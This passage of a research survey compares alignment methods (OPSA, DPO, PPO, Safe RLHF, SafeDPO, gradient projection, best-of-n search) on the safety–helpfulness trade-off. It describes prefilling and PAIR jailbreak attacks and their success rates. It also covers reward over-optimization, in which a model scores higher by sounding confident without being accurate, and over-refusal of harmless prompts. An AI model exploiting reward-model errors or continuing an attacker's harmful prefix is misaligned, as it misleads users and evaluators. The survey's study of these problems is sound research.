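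During training, the on-policy method, OPSA, has the model answer each prompt without any extra instruction. A frozen copy of the original model processes the same text with an added instruction that encourages refusal for harmful prompts and help for harmless ones. At every token, training moves the model's probabilities towards those of the copy. Both methods used prompts from the same dataset and updated all the model's parameters.

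Each arrow in the table points from the off-policy result to the on-policy one. The reasoning score is the average across five mathematics, science and programming tests.

| Model | Harmful answers (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0 → 15.4 | 14.8 → 6.4 | 44.3 → 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8 → 3.9 | 4.6 → 11.9 | 67.8 → 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1 → 1.9 | 8.1 → 6.2 | 83.3 → 86.6 |
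| R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.0 → 32.3 | 13.9 → 6.3 | 57.6 → 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 10.0 → 8.8 | 8.0 → 4.1 | 71.1 → 71.8 |

Fu and colleagues combine harmful answers and over-refusal into one safety score, which rose by 4.00 points on average, while reasoning rose by 3.04. OPSA dominated ThinkSafe on these two scores in all five models, but in only three when harmful answers and over-refusal were measured separately. Qwen3-1.7B gave far fewer harmful answers but refused more harmless requests, which could be just movement along a frontier.

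Safety training with ThinkSafe lowered reasoning scores by 3.5 points on average, while OPSA lowered them by only 0.4, so most of the loss was avoidable. More than half of OPSA's advantage came from one programming test, HumanEval, on which each model had one attempt per problem, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

An analysis of individual tokens suggests why the method helps. Fu and colleagues gave 500 harmful prompts to the smallest Qwen model and measured where its predictions differed from those of a copy given a safety instruction. The differences were largest in the first ten tokens and on openings such as "Sure" and "Here". Training a model to imitate a stored response gives every token the same weight, including hundreds that have little to do with whether it refuses. OPSA changes the model mainly where its predictions differ from the safer copy's, so it disrupts other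 abilities less.

Attacks on the opening of a response were therefore much less successful. When the attacker wrote the first words of a harmful answer, the success rate against R1-Distill-1.5B was 14.3% with ThinkSafe and 3.6% with OPSA. However, the PAIR attack succeeded more often against three of the five OPSA models.

The experiment compares single points, and it changes more than the timing of the responses. ThinkSafe imitates one chosen token at each step, whereas OPSA matches the copy's probabilities for all possible tokens, which carry more information. The two methods also use different instructions. Fu and colleagues chose OPSA's instruction for harmful prompts from 30 candidates by how often each turned the original model's unsafe answers into safe ones. When they trained three models with instructions whose success rates ranged from 9% to 78%, a higher rate always led to fewer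 harmful answers. Some of OPSA's safety gain may therefore come from a better instruction.

### The algorithm or the model's own responses

Several of these results suggest that the source of the responses matters more than the algorithm. DPO made up most of its deficit on HH-RLHF once it trained on the model's own responses. KLQ and PPO, which both train on the model's own responses, performed almost identically. The source may also explain why DPO did so well in 2023. The film-review task compared continuations from the reference model, so DPO's data covered what that model was likely to write. The HH-RLHF comparisons that Xu and colleagues used came from other models.

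Programming is the strongest counterexample. Xu and colleagues gave iterative DPO nearly perfect labels by running each program against test cases, but the 34-billion-parameter model solved only 34.2% of the easiest APPS problems. This was lower than before training and about ten percentage points below the result with PPO. Some of the data were off-policy, because the researchers used a correct program from the dataset whenever all five of the model's attempts failed. That happens most often on hard problems, where good examples are most important for DPO.

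On-policy training also uses more information. PPO and iterative DPO obtain a reward for every new response, while ordinary DPO uses only the original comparisons. Part of their advantage could come from these extra labels rather than from the on-policy responses themselves. To separate the two effects, one could use the same reward model to label equal numbers of old and new responses, train DPO on each set, and run PPO with that reward model as a third arm. If DPO did better with the new responses, the source of the responses would matter even with equal numbers of labels. Any remaining gap to PPO at equal KL divergence would point to the algorithm. Sweeping the safety weight in all three arms would show whether these effects also appear in the safety–helpfulness frontier.

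## Experiments with constrained training

PPO and DPO usually optimize a single reward with a fixed balance between safety and helpfulness. Constrained training replaces that balance with a limit on harm. In theory, every limit has an equivalent weight in the single reward. A constraint should therefore beat a tuned weighted sum only if the network's frontier curves inward in places, or if a penalty that changes during training leads to a better solution than a fixed one. Safe RLHF and its successors don't clearly demonstrate either case. Their main benefit is that developers don't have to search for the right weight.

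### Safe RLHF and seven fixed weights

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, started from Alpaca-7B, which already followed instructions. Crowdworkers ranked its responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also marked each response as safe or harmful. They agreed more often on helpfulness (69%) and safety (67%) than on a single overall preference (62%). The researchers then trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings and safety marks. C is meant to be positive for harmful responses and negative for safe ones.

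Ideally, no response would have a positive cost. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. PPO maximizes

average R − λ · (average C + d),

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. Training alternates between updating the model and updating the multiplier λ, which rises while the average cost is above −d and falls once it is below. In a simple version with a step size of 0.1, an average cost 3 points above the limit would raise λ from 1 to 1.3, and harm would count for more in the next update.

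A model can meet a limit on average cost while still producing harmful responses. Three responses with a cost of −10 and one with a cost of +20 average −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though a quarter of the responses are harmful.

After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts had fallen from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human judges rated the model much more helpful. But every round used new preference data, and the last two added prompts from researchers who had deliberately attacked the model. The effect of the constraint therefore can't be separated from that of the rest of the procedure.

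Dai and colleagues replaced λ with a fixed weight ν, so that PPO maximized R − νC. They trained models with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and used GPT-4 to compare each with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and harmlessness. With weights of 0.5 and below, the models became more helpful at the expense of harmlessness, and with weights of 5 and above, the reverse happened. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

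Unlike most later studies, this one swept the baseline's weight, but only two of the values tested are in the useful range between 0.5 and 5. A changing penalty may have helped PPO find a better solution. The runs may also have drifted by different amounts or used different cost models. Dai and colleagues write that their method reduces to a fixed weight if one stops updating λ and removes the safety classification from the cost model. If the fixed-weight runs used that weaker cost model, their objective was different too.

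One could test whether the changing penalty itself improves the optimization by running PPO again with ν fixed at the final value of λ, keeping the cost model and KL divergence the same. If the new run matched Safe RLHF, the constraint would only have found the right weight. If it fell short over several seeds, the changing penalty would have helped. Either way, Safe RLHF has the practical advantage of finding a good balance without a grid of seven runs.

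### Constrained DPO as a search over weights

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, removed reinforcement learning from the procedure. Their method, C-DPO, still needs a reward model and a cost model, and works as follows:

1. Choose a value of λ and score both responses in every stored pair by R − λC.
2. Draw a winner for each pair, with the higher-scoring response more likely to win.
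3. Train a model with DPO on the new labels.
4. Measure the average cost of its responses, raise λ if the cost is over the limit or lower it if not, and repeat.
5. Keep the model with the highest reward among those that meet the limit.

They trained Llama-2-7B on 15,000 pairs and scored five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts. For comparison they used Beaver-v1, the model from the first round of Safe RLHF.

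| Model | Average reward (higher is better) | Average cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |

Neither C-DPO model dominates Beaver-v1, because both have higher reward but also higher cost. Both beat random routing between DPO and Beaver-v1, which would give a reward of about 3.0 at a cost of −0.58 and 0.9 at a cost of −9.47. However, Beaver-v1 started from Alpaca-7B rather than Llama-2-7B, so the gap may come from the base model.

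Liu and colleagues call λ = 0.4 the best setting because it gives the highest reward while keeping the average cost within the limit of zero. But costs vary so much between responses that, if they were roughly normally distributed, more than 40% would be positive, so the model may still respond harmfully almost half the time.

C-DPO trains each model on a weighted sum with a fixed λ, and uses the constraint only to choose which λ to try next and which model to keep. It therefore can't show whether a constraint can reach trade-offs that a weighted sum can't. Each λ requires a full DPO run, although the whole procedure fits on one 40-gigabyte processor.

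### SafeDPO and the strictest limit

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returned to the stricter requirement that no response be unsafe. In its theory, every unsafe response has a reward of minus infinity, so the optimal model never gives one. Among safe responses, the optimal model is the reference model reweighted by helpfulness, as in ordinary DPO.

The method edits the preference data before training. If the more helpful response in a pair is safe, the pair stays as it is. If only the less helpful response is safe, the method swaps the labels so that the safe response is preferred. If both are unsafe, it drops the pair. DPO then trains on the remaining pairs, with an optional margin Δ that pushes safe and unsafe responses further apart. The method needs no reward model, cost model or newly sampled responses, which makes it much simpler than Safe RLHF.

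SafeDPO can also be expressed as a weighted sum. Kim and colleagues' proof subtracts the same penalty from the reward of every unsafe response and lets that penalty grow without limit, so SafeDPO aims for the safest end of a sweep over penalties. They also prove that Δ does not change the optimum, which means that varying Δ should not trace a frontier. Consistent with this, the share of harmless responses stayed high as they raised Δ from 0 to 20.

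They trained on about 27,000 pairs, starting from a fine-tuned Alpaca-7B. The DPO and Safe RLHF baselines started from the same model. SACPO and P-SACPO, two other methods for constrained alignment, were public models trained on the same dataset. On XSTest, the results were:

| Method | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0 | 14.5 |
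| DPO, only pairs with a safe winner | 0.4 | 26.5 |
| P-SACPO | 1.2 | 84.5 |
| SACPO | 2.4 | 86.0 |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2 | 84.5 |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 4.0 | 81.5 |
| SafeDPO | 12.4 | 100 |

SafeDPO is the safest model but refuses the most harmless prompts, so it dominates none of the others. The theory of hazard discrimination gives an estimate of how much of its safety came from refusing more often. A model that could tell hazardous requests from harmless ones as well as P-SACPO, but refused 12.4% of the harmless ones, would be expected to handle about 98.5% of the unsafe prompts safely, or all but three of the 200. SafeDPO's perfect score is only slightly better, and the difference could be due to chance. The estimate is rough because a response can be harmless without being a refusal.

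SACPO dominates Safe RLHF in the table, but only by two harmless prompts and three unsafe ones. The gap between SafeDPO and DPO on filtered pairs is far larger. This gap shows that removing pairs with unsafe winners isn't enough; training also has to penalize unsafe responses.

Human judges found almost no difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF. Five annotators rated two responses to each of 100 questions:

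| Method | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.430 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

Two very different algorithms reached nearly the same point, with more than twice the safety of the fine-tuned model and a little over half its helpfulness. SafeDPO used a simpler procedure, but the comparison is no evidence that it moved the frontier outward. The plots for the five values of Δ show each baseline as a single horizontal line rather than a sweep. DPO on helpfulness labels and DPO on harmlessness labels are the two ends of a weighted-sum sweep, so a few runs with mixed labels would fill in the points between them.

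### A Lagrangian at inference time

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) also apply the multiplier, but without training the language model, in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. They sample responses from the reference model on a small set of prompts and weight each by exp((r − λc)/τ), where r and c are its reward and cost. The weighted average cost estimates how harmful the KL-penalized optimum would be at that λ. This average never rises as λ increases, so a binary search quickly finds the λ at which it meets the limit. Best-of-n then returns the response with the highest r − λc.

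The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. They also plotted best-of-n's average reward and cost over a range of λ, which amounts to a sweep of fixed weights. The calibrated λ was close to the point where the cost curve crossed the limit. Smaller values pushed the cost over the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary. In this experiment, the constraint selects a point on the curve that the sweep already produces.

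The match between λ and the cost limit is exact for the KL-penalized optimum. Chittepu and colleagues describe it as exact for best-of-n too, but best-of-n can differ considerably from that optimum, as in the toy example where best-of-16 mostly refused. Measuring best-of-n's own cost on the calibration prompts and using those measurements to search for λ would avoid the mismatch.

With separate reward and cost models as judges, calibrated best-of-n on Llama was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, but Safe RLHF had the best overall balance. The comparison doesn't show how the methods would rank at equal compute.

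When GPT-4o-mini judged the same methods, best-of-n's scores hardly changed with λ. Across all methods and settings, its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. A judge whose two ratings are so closely correlated can't distinguish well between points along a frontier. Kim and colleagues similarly suspect that GPT-4 favours safer responses when it rates helpfulness. The original case for Safe RLHF over fixed weights relies on GPT-4's judgements, so a replication should include separate human ratings.

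### Projecting gradients

Another kind of constraint limits how training may change the model's parameters, to preserve its general abilities. For the second axis, these studies mostly use performance on general benchmarks, such as mathematics and factual knowledge. They therefore measure the alignment tax more than the conflict between safety and helpfulness, since a model could keep all its mathematical ability and still refuse many harmless requests.

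*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* presents OGPSA, a method that computes gradients on small samples of general data and removes from each safety gradient any part that lies along them. For example, if the safety gradient is (−3, 4) and the gradient for general ability is (1, 0), a step against the safety gradient would raise the general loss. Adding three times the general gradient gives (0, 4), and a small step against this new gradient improves safety while leaving the general loss almost unchanged.

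The projected gradient is therefore a weighted sum whose weight is recalculated during training. It is meant to reach the point on Young's frontier where capability stays the same. The projection also removes any overlap that would have improved capability, so it is designed to prevent gains as well as losses.

The experiments used 10,000 safety examples and two models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows unweighted averages over four safety tests and six general ones, without projection and then with it:

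| Model and training | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 79.8 → 80.1 | 47.0 → 48.7 |
| Llama, DPO | 72.9 → 73.8 | 40.4 → 49.2 |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | 79.7 → 80.0 | 43.1 → 47.9 |
| Qwen, SFT | 85.4 → 83.1 | 53.7 → 55.7 |
| Qwen, DPO | 72.6 → 78.9 | 55.3 → 56.5 |
| Qwen, SFT then DPO | 88.4 → 87.8 | 51.8 → 55.0 |

Projection dominates plain training in four of the six cases, though the average safety gains on Llama are all below one point and combine large changes on individual tests. After DPO, for example, projection lowered Llama's score on StrongReject, a test of harmful requests, from 97.7 to 85.9 but raised its XSTest score from 81 to 95. In the other two cases, average safety fell, but projection kept about two and three points more general ability than random routing between the original and the plainly trained model would at the same safety.

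Part of the tax under plain training was therefore avoidable, but the experiment doesn't show that projection was necessary to avoid it. The closest baseline was an ordinary weighted sum, which mixed 10,000 general examples into the safety data and preserved some abilities but lost much of the safety gain. Only one mixture was tested, and a smaller share of general data might have done better. Compute also differed, with SFT taking 1 hour 49 minutes, projection 2 hours 56 minutes and the mixture 4 hours 5 minutes. The paper leaves stronger baselines with equal compute to future work, but in multi-task learning such baselines erased the apparent advantage of projection.

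### Selecting attention heads

In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) restricted which parts of the network could change. A language model contains many attention heads, small components that control which earlier tokens influence the current one. For each head, they measured how strongly the safety and general-ability gradients opposed each other, then multiplied this by a factor that is large if disabling the head affects general ability more than safety. They trained only the quarter of heads for which the resulting score was lowest.

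Each result is an average over three random seeds. The first number in each pair is general ability and the second is safety.

| Heads trained | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
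| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

The random quarter of heads is a control for the low-conflict quarter because both have the same number of trainable parameters. On Llama, training a random quarter preserved 21 more points of general ability than training all heads. Choosing the low-conflict heads instead preserved another 3.5 points but lost 1.8 points of safety. The low-conflict quarter dominates the random one only on Qwen. Most of the improvement over full training on Llama and Qwen therefore came from training fewer heads, and a smaller part came from selecting the low-conflict ones.

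Cai and colleagues also combined head selection with PCGrad, a projection method. By their own averages, the combination dominates PCGrad applied to all heads only on Qwen, though they report that it does so consistently. On Llama it comes close, gaining five points of general ability and losing 0.1 points of safety. On Mistral it gains 6.4 points of safety but loses 2.1 points of general ability.

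All the runs used the same learning rate and one pass through the data. This makes the comparison between quarters fair but may handicap full training, which changes four times as many heads at the same rate. Full training cut Llama's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 87.4 to 20.8, and in the published examples the model gives answers without working. A lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have prevented much of that drop. Varying both for full training would show how much of the advantage comes from head selection.

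## Experiments that add compute: more samples, longer training, larger models

A method can do worse in a comparison only because it had too little compute. Developers can add compute by sampling more responses per prompt, training for longer, or using a larger model. Extra samples help if the model can already give a good response but rarely does. Longer training helps if the optimizer stopped before finding the best policy the network can represent. A larger model helps if the smaller network can't represent a better policy. An experiment that increases all three together may move the frontier outward without showing which of them had limited the earlier results.

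### More samples per answer

In the toy example with the rare partial answer, best-of-128 improved both safety and helpfulness because a single reward combined the two scores. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, studied how to train a model when the reward used for selection will vary, with some users keeping the most helpful of n responses and others the most harmless.

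Their mathematical example treats a response as a number y between 0 and 1. One reward, 1 − y², is highest at 0, and the other, 1 − (1 − y)², is highest at 1. A model trained on the average of the two always answers 0.5 and earns 0.75 on each. If each user instead draws two responses and keeps the one that scores higher on their own reward, the best model spreads its responses evenly between 0 and 1, and each user earns 0.83 on average. As users draw more responses, the best model places more of its responses near 0 and 1.

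The model doesn't achieve this by finding better compromises. The response that scores highest on the first reward gets 0.83 on it but only 0.50 on the second. Its average of 0.67 is lower than the 0.75 that a constant answer of 0.5 would get.

For the main experiment, Takakura and colleagues trained a version of Alpaca-7B on HH-RLHF prompts with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt. The objective was

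w · H + (1 − w) · S,

where H is the average helpfulness reward of the most helpful of four responses, and S is the average harmlessness reward of the most harmless of four. The baseline was ordinary training on a weighted sum of the two average rewards. They swept w in both arms and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every run had the same target divergence from the reference model. Reward models with 4 billion parameters guided the training, and separate ones with 32 billion scored the results on 1,000 prompts.

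The new objective required changing each response's reward in GRPO to a measure of how much the best-of-n score would rise if the model gave that response more often. For n = 4, an extra point of the original reward adds 4Q³ to this measure, where Q is the share of the model's responses that score lower. That is 0.5 for a median response and 2.9 for one at the 90th percentile, so the model gains much more from improving its best responses than its typical ones.

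With a single response per prompt, the new models did no better than the baseline, which was trained directly for that case by ordinary training. With best-of-4, their frontier lay outside the baseline's. Results were similar with n = 8 and with Mistral 7B as the starting model. The paper plots the frontiers without giving numbers, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

Both arms used the same number of samples and the same target divergence, so the gain over the baseline came from the training objective, though it appeared only when extra samples were available. The objective measures helpfulness and harmlessness on different responses, each selected for only one of the two scores. If the plotted scores are defined the same way, the gain doesn't require any single response to do well on both.

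The car-thief request shows how misleading such a frontier could be. Suppose one model always gives the safe overview, which scores 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness. A second model gives the full answer half the time and refuses the other half. If the best of four samples is selected separately for each score, the second model averages 0.94 on both, because four samples have a 94% chance of including a refusal and the same chance of including a full answer. Yet every response it gives is either harmful or useless. If one sample were instead selected by an equally weighted sum of the two scores, the first model would get a reward of 0.8 and the second 0.5.

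Selecting a separate response for each score makes sense if the system knows which score matters for each request, for example because a classifier has already flagged the dangerous ones. To test whether more samples ease the trade-off itself, experimenters should select one response by a weighted reward and measure both scores on it. Running this test on both arms at n = 1, 4 and 16 would also separate the effect of sampling from that of the new objective.

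The problem doesn't arise when a task has only one standard of success. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, trained Gemma 2B to solve mathematics problems with best-of-n sampling. Its best-of-32 accuracy rose from 26.8% to 30.8%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 60% to 67%. This is good evidence that ordinary training can leave a model poorly suited to search, but it involves no trade-off between two scores.

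### Search as a defence against attacks

A system can use more compute to avoid harm by having a safety classifier guide its search for a response. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B under a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and the model has to continue. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 89.7% of the time on Harmful HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts.

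Best-of-n generates complete responses and scores each once. Beam search and tree search score partial responses and continue the most promising ones. Here they did worse than best-of-n for the same compute, although they often help in mathematics. At about 90 TFLOP (90 trillion arithmetic operations), the attack succeeded about 50% of the time against best-of-n, 70% against beam search and 80% against tree search. The searches used much of their compute on the classifier, even though it had only 1 billion parameters, because they called it for every candidate continuation.

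Qiu and colleagues reduced this cost by training a version of the classifier that predicts the safety of every possible next token in a single call. At equal compute, the attack success rates were:

| Defence | Ai2 Refusals (%) | Harmful HEx-PHI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 89.7 |
| Tree search | 43.5 | 79.4 |
| Beam search | 41.5 | 75.8 |
| Best-of-n | 28.5 | 58.2 |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5 | 40.9 |

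The attack success rate continued to fall as SAFFRON-1 kept more partial responses at once. On Harmful HEx-PHI, it was 82.7% with one partial response, 49.7% with 16 and 33.6% with 64, an average drop of about eight points per doubling. SAFFRON-1 needed about 60 TFLOP to reach roughly 40%, while the best of the other methods needed 190. Generating 32 tokens once with a model of this size takes about half a TFLOP, excluding the prompt. If the budgets are per request, the defence therefore uses up to about a hundred times as much compute as an ordinary short answer.

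The language model itself never changed, so it could already continue the attacker's text safely but seldom did. Its weakness under attack was therefore partly a failure to find safe continuations. It is unclear whether the search also reduces helpfulness, because Qiu and colleagues compared helpfulness only in a few examples, all of them harmful requests. Those examples are encouraging. When asked how to hide self-harm scars from family, the model with SAFFRON-1 encouraged openness and seeking support, while a model trained specifically against prefilling attacks gave a stock refusal.

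A search that keeps the responses a classifier scores as safest doesn't select for useful detail, and it might turn harmless requests into refusals. Running SAFFRON-1 on XSTest's harmless questions at each search width would add the missing measure of helpfulness. Adding a helpfulness reward to the search and varying its weight would trace a frontier for each compute budget. Longer responses would also be a harder test, because the model wrote at most 32 tokens in these experiments and an answer that starts well could become harmful later.

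### Longer training

A model isn't necessarily at its best at the end of a longer training run. *Value Alignment Tax* gives an example, though its scores concern values rather than safety and helpfulness. It trains Qwen3-4B to give less weight to power as a value. Gain measures how far the target value moved in the intended direction. Coupling measures how much the model's values shifted together, so lower is better.

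| Training step | SFT gain | SFT coupling | DPO gain | DPO coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.081 | 0.124 | −0.005 | 0.122 |
| 120 | 0.029 | 0.112 | 0.120 | 0.126 |
| 160 | 0.012 | 0.121 | 0.103 | 0.141 |
| 240 | −0.028 | 0.124 | 0.125 | 0.131 |
| 280 | −0.013 | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.134 |
| 348 | −0.008 | 0.128 | 0.109 | 0.158 |

The checkpoint at step 120 dominates the final one for both methods, although the final one had almost three times as much training. DPO made nearly all its progress by step 120. After that, its gain stayed about level, while its coupling mostly rose. DPO's gain is clearly higher than SFT's in the published values, although the paper's discussion says the opposite.

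The frontier of the pooled checkpoints contains two from each method, steps 120 and 280 for SFT and steps 120 and 240 for DPO. Comparing only the final checkpoints would have missed all four. However, the coupling score had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02 in the same paper's prompting experiments, and most of the gaps between neighbouring checkpoints are no larger than that.

Longer training also brings diminishing returns. Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of PPO training, which fits the local geometry in Young's theory. Two runs of different lengths therefore differ in how far the model has drifted from its starting point, as well as in how close it is to convergence.

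A trade-off can be temporary if a model learns one goal faster than the other. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly. Brevity improved quickly, while accuracy kept improving for much longer. With fixed reward weights, training keeps rewarding a goal that the model has almost reached. Lu and colleagues tried two ways of changing the weights during training.

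The first method starts with weights that a person has chosen. After each step, it measures how much the new model adds to the hypervolume of the frontier on validation problems. It then multiplies all the rewards in the next step by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the model added more.

The second method sets the weights automatically. It calculates a separate gradient for each goal and raises the weight of goals whose gradients are large and point in the same direction as the other goals' gradients. In one run, the weight on brevity fell from about 0.33 to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

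With GRPO, the gradient-based method averaged 83.6% accuracy and 650 tokens per response over its frontier. The fixed weights that favoured accuracy reached the same accuracy but used 831 tokens, with slightly lower clarity. The table shows the average number of training steps each method took to reach the models on its frontier. Lu and colleagues ran separate baselines for the two methods.

| Algorithm | Fixed weights → hypervolume-guided | Fixed weights → gradient-based |
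|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.5 → 64.0 | 71.5 → 62.6 |
| REINFORCE | 63.8 → 65.5 | 68.5 → 67.2 |
| RLOO | 61.1 → 62.5 | 68.7 → 60.5 |

The hypervolume-guided method took about as many steps as fixed weights, while the gradient-based one took 6.1 fewer on average, or about 9%. The gradient-based method may not save compute, though, because it calculates three gradients per step, although Lu and colleagues limited the extra computation by using only the middle layers. In the translation experiments of Xin and colleagues, calculating separate gradients cut training speed by more than half, which would easily outweigh taking 9% fewer steps.

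Each method's count is for reaching its own frontier, so the table doesn't show how long fixed weights would take to reach the better frontier. Continuing the fixed-weight runs would show whether they catch up. If they did, slow convergence caused the gap. If they stayed behind, changing the weights led training to solutions that the three fixed weightings missed, though a denser sweep of fixed weights might still find them.

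The most safety-related of these experiments used SafeSQL, a set of programming tasks in which the model writes database queries. One score measures whether a query returns the correct results, and the other measures whether it resists attacks that insert malicious commands. Both dynamic methods reached better combinations of the two scores than fixed weights did. A query can be both correct and secure, so a trade-off between these scores is likely to be an artifact. That may not be true of requests where every useful detail makes the answer more dangerous.

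### Larger models

Lu and colleagues found the trade-off harder to improve in Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These models consistently lost accuracy when their responses got shorter, and dynamic weights helped little. They suggest that pretraining had already brought the models close to their limits, or that the models lacked the capacity to learn some of the goals. Parameter count can't fully explain the result, because Qwen3-8B is about the same size and improved in both accuracy and brevity.

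In an older, classic experiment on model size, Bai and colleagues trained reward models, which they called preference models, in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the last. A model trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting which response people judged more harmless, and vice versa. When trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data, larger models predicted both kinds of judgement better and were much less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture.

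A likely reason is that the two kinds of data reward different behaviour on different prompts. People asking for help prefer a thorough answer, but when the request is for a robbery plan, a thorough answer is worse than a less detailed one. A small reward model may learn a single preference about something like detail and apply it to every prompt, so the data mixture determines whether it rewards or penalises detail overall. A larger model can learn which standard applies to which prompts.

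This means that limited capacity causes part of the conflict in small reward models. It doesn't show that larger assistants have better frontiers. Even with a perfect reward model, a small assistant might be unable to write the safe overview of car theft. Testing the effect of the assistant's capacity would require sweeping the safety weight for assistants of several sizes with the reward models fixed.

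Bai and colleagues trained assistants of all seven sizes against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model, but they varied only the size of the assistants, not the balance between safety and helpfulness. Nearly all the comparisons came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model was trained on few responses like those of the smaller assistants. The smaller assistants were also harder to train stably. A gap between sizes could therefore come partly from the data and the training rather than capacity. Even so, assistants more than fifty times smaller than the largest learned to score higher on the reward model.

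In more recent on-policy distillation experiments by Fu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B trained with OPSA gave fewer harmful answers, refused fewer harmless requests and reasoned better than either the 0.6- or the 1.7-billion-parameter version. When trained with ThinkSafe instead, it still gave the fewest harmful answers but refused more harmless requests than the 1.7-billion-parameter model. It therefore dominated that model under OPSA but not under ThinkSafe.

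The three Qwen models also started from different reference models with different abilities, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of capacity from what the larger models had learned before safety training. Almost any test of size has this problem, because experimenters can hold the post-training objective and data fixed but can't start a small and a large network from the same model.

Making reward models larger may also stop helping at some point. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) reports accuracies on HH-RLHF comparisons of 58.9% for a reward model with 410 million parameters, 71.7% for one with 7 billion and 72.0% for one with 13 billion. The smallest belongs to a different model family, so the first increase isn't due to size alone. The other two are both Llama chat models, and nearly doubling the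 size added less than half a percentage point. Disagreement among the people who labelled the data may explain this, since no reward model can reliably predict choices on which people differ.

### When more compute only raises the proxy

Each increase in samples, training or assistant size makes it easier to find high-reward responses, including ones that score well because of mistakes in the reward model. Exploiting these mistakes is called over-optimization. The proxy reward and the gold reward rise together at first, but later the proxy keeps rising while the gold reward levels off and then falls. Qin and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the fixed set of responses the reward model learned from and the language model's responses, which keep changing during training and become harder for the reward model to score reliably.

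Bai and colleagues published an example of such a mistake, in which someone asks how American presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant says it doesn't know. In the other, it gives a detailed, official-sounding explanation with errors, such as a total of 270 electors. Their reward models scored the second response much higher. A model trained against such a reward model could raise its helpfulness score by sounding confident and thorough, without becoming more accurate.

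"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" tested the robustness of its reward models by splitting the comparison data in half and training separate reward models on each half. PPO trained the assistant against one set, and the other set scored the results. The two sets' scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the assistant higher scores than the independent one did. Larger reward models were more robust. When small assistants were trained against reward models of their own size, the 52-billion-parameter reward model eventually gave them low scores.

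The test probably understates the problem. Two reward models trained on similar data can share the same mistakes, as Bai and colleagues point out, and then neither model's scores will reveal them. The evaluation by Takakura and colleagues has a similar weakness because its 32-billion-parameter judges, though much larger than the reward models used in training, come from the same Qwen family.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, described the decline with formulas. They used a large reward model as the gold standard, trained smaller proxies on its judgements, and then optimized the proxies with best-of-n and PPO. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, the gain in gold reward was approximately

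d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for PPO.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, and the gain would be gone at d = 5, a divergence of 25. Under the usual formula for best-of-n's divergence, the peak corresponds to about 1,400 samples, so best-of-4 or best-of-64 would be well below it. With a less accurate reward model, the peak would come much sooner. Larger proxy reward models reached higher peaks.

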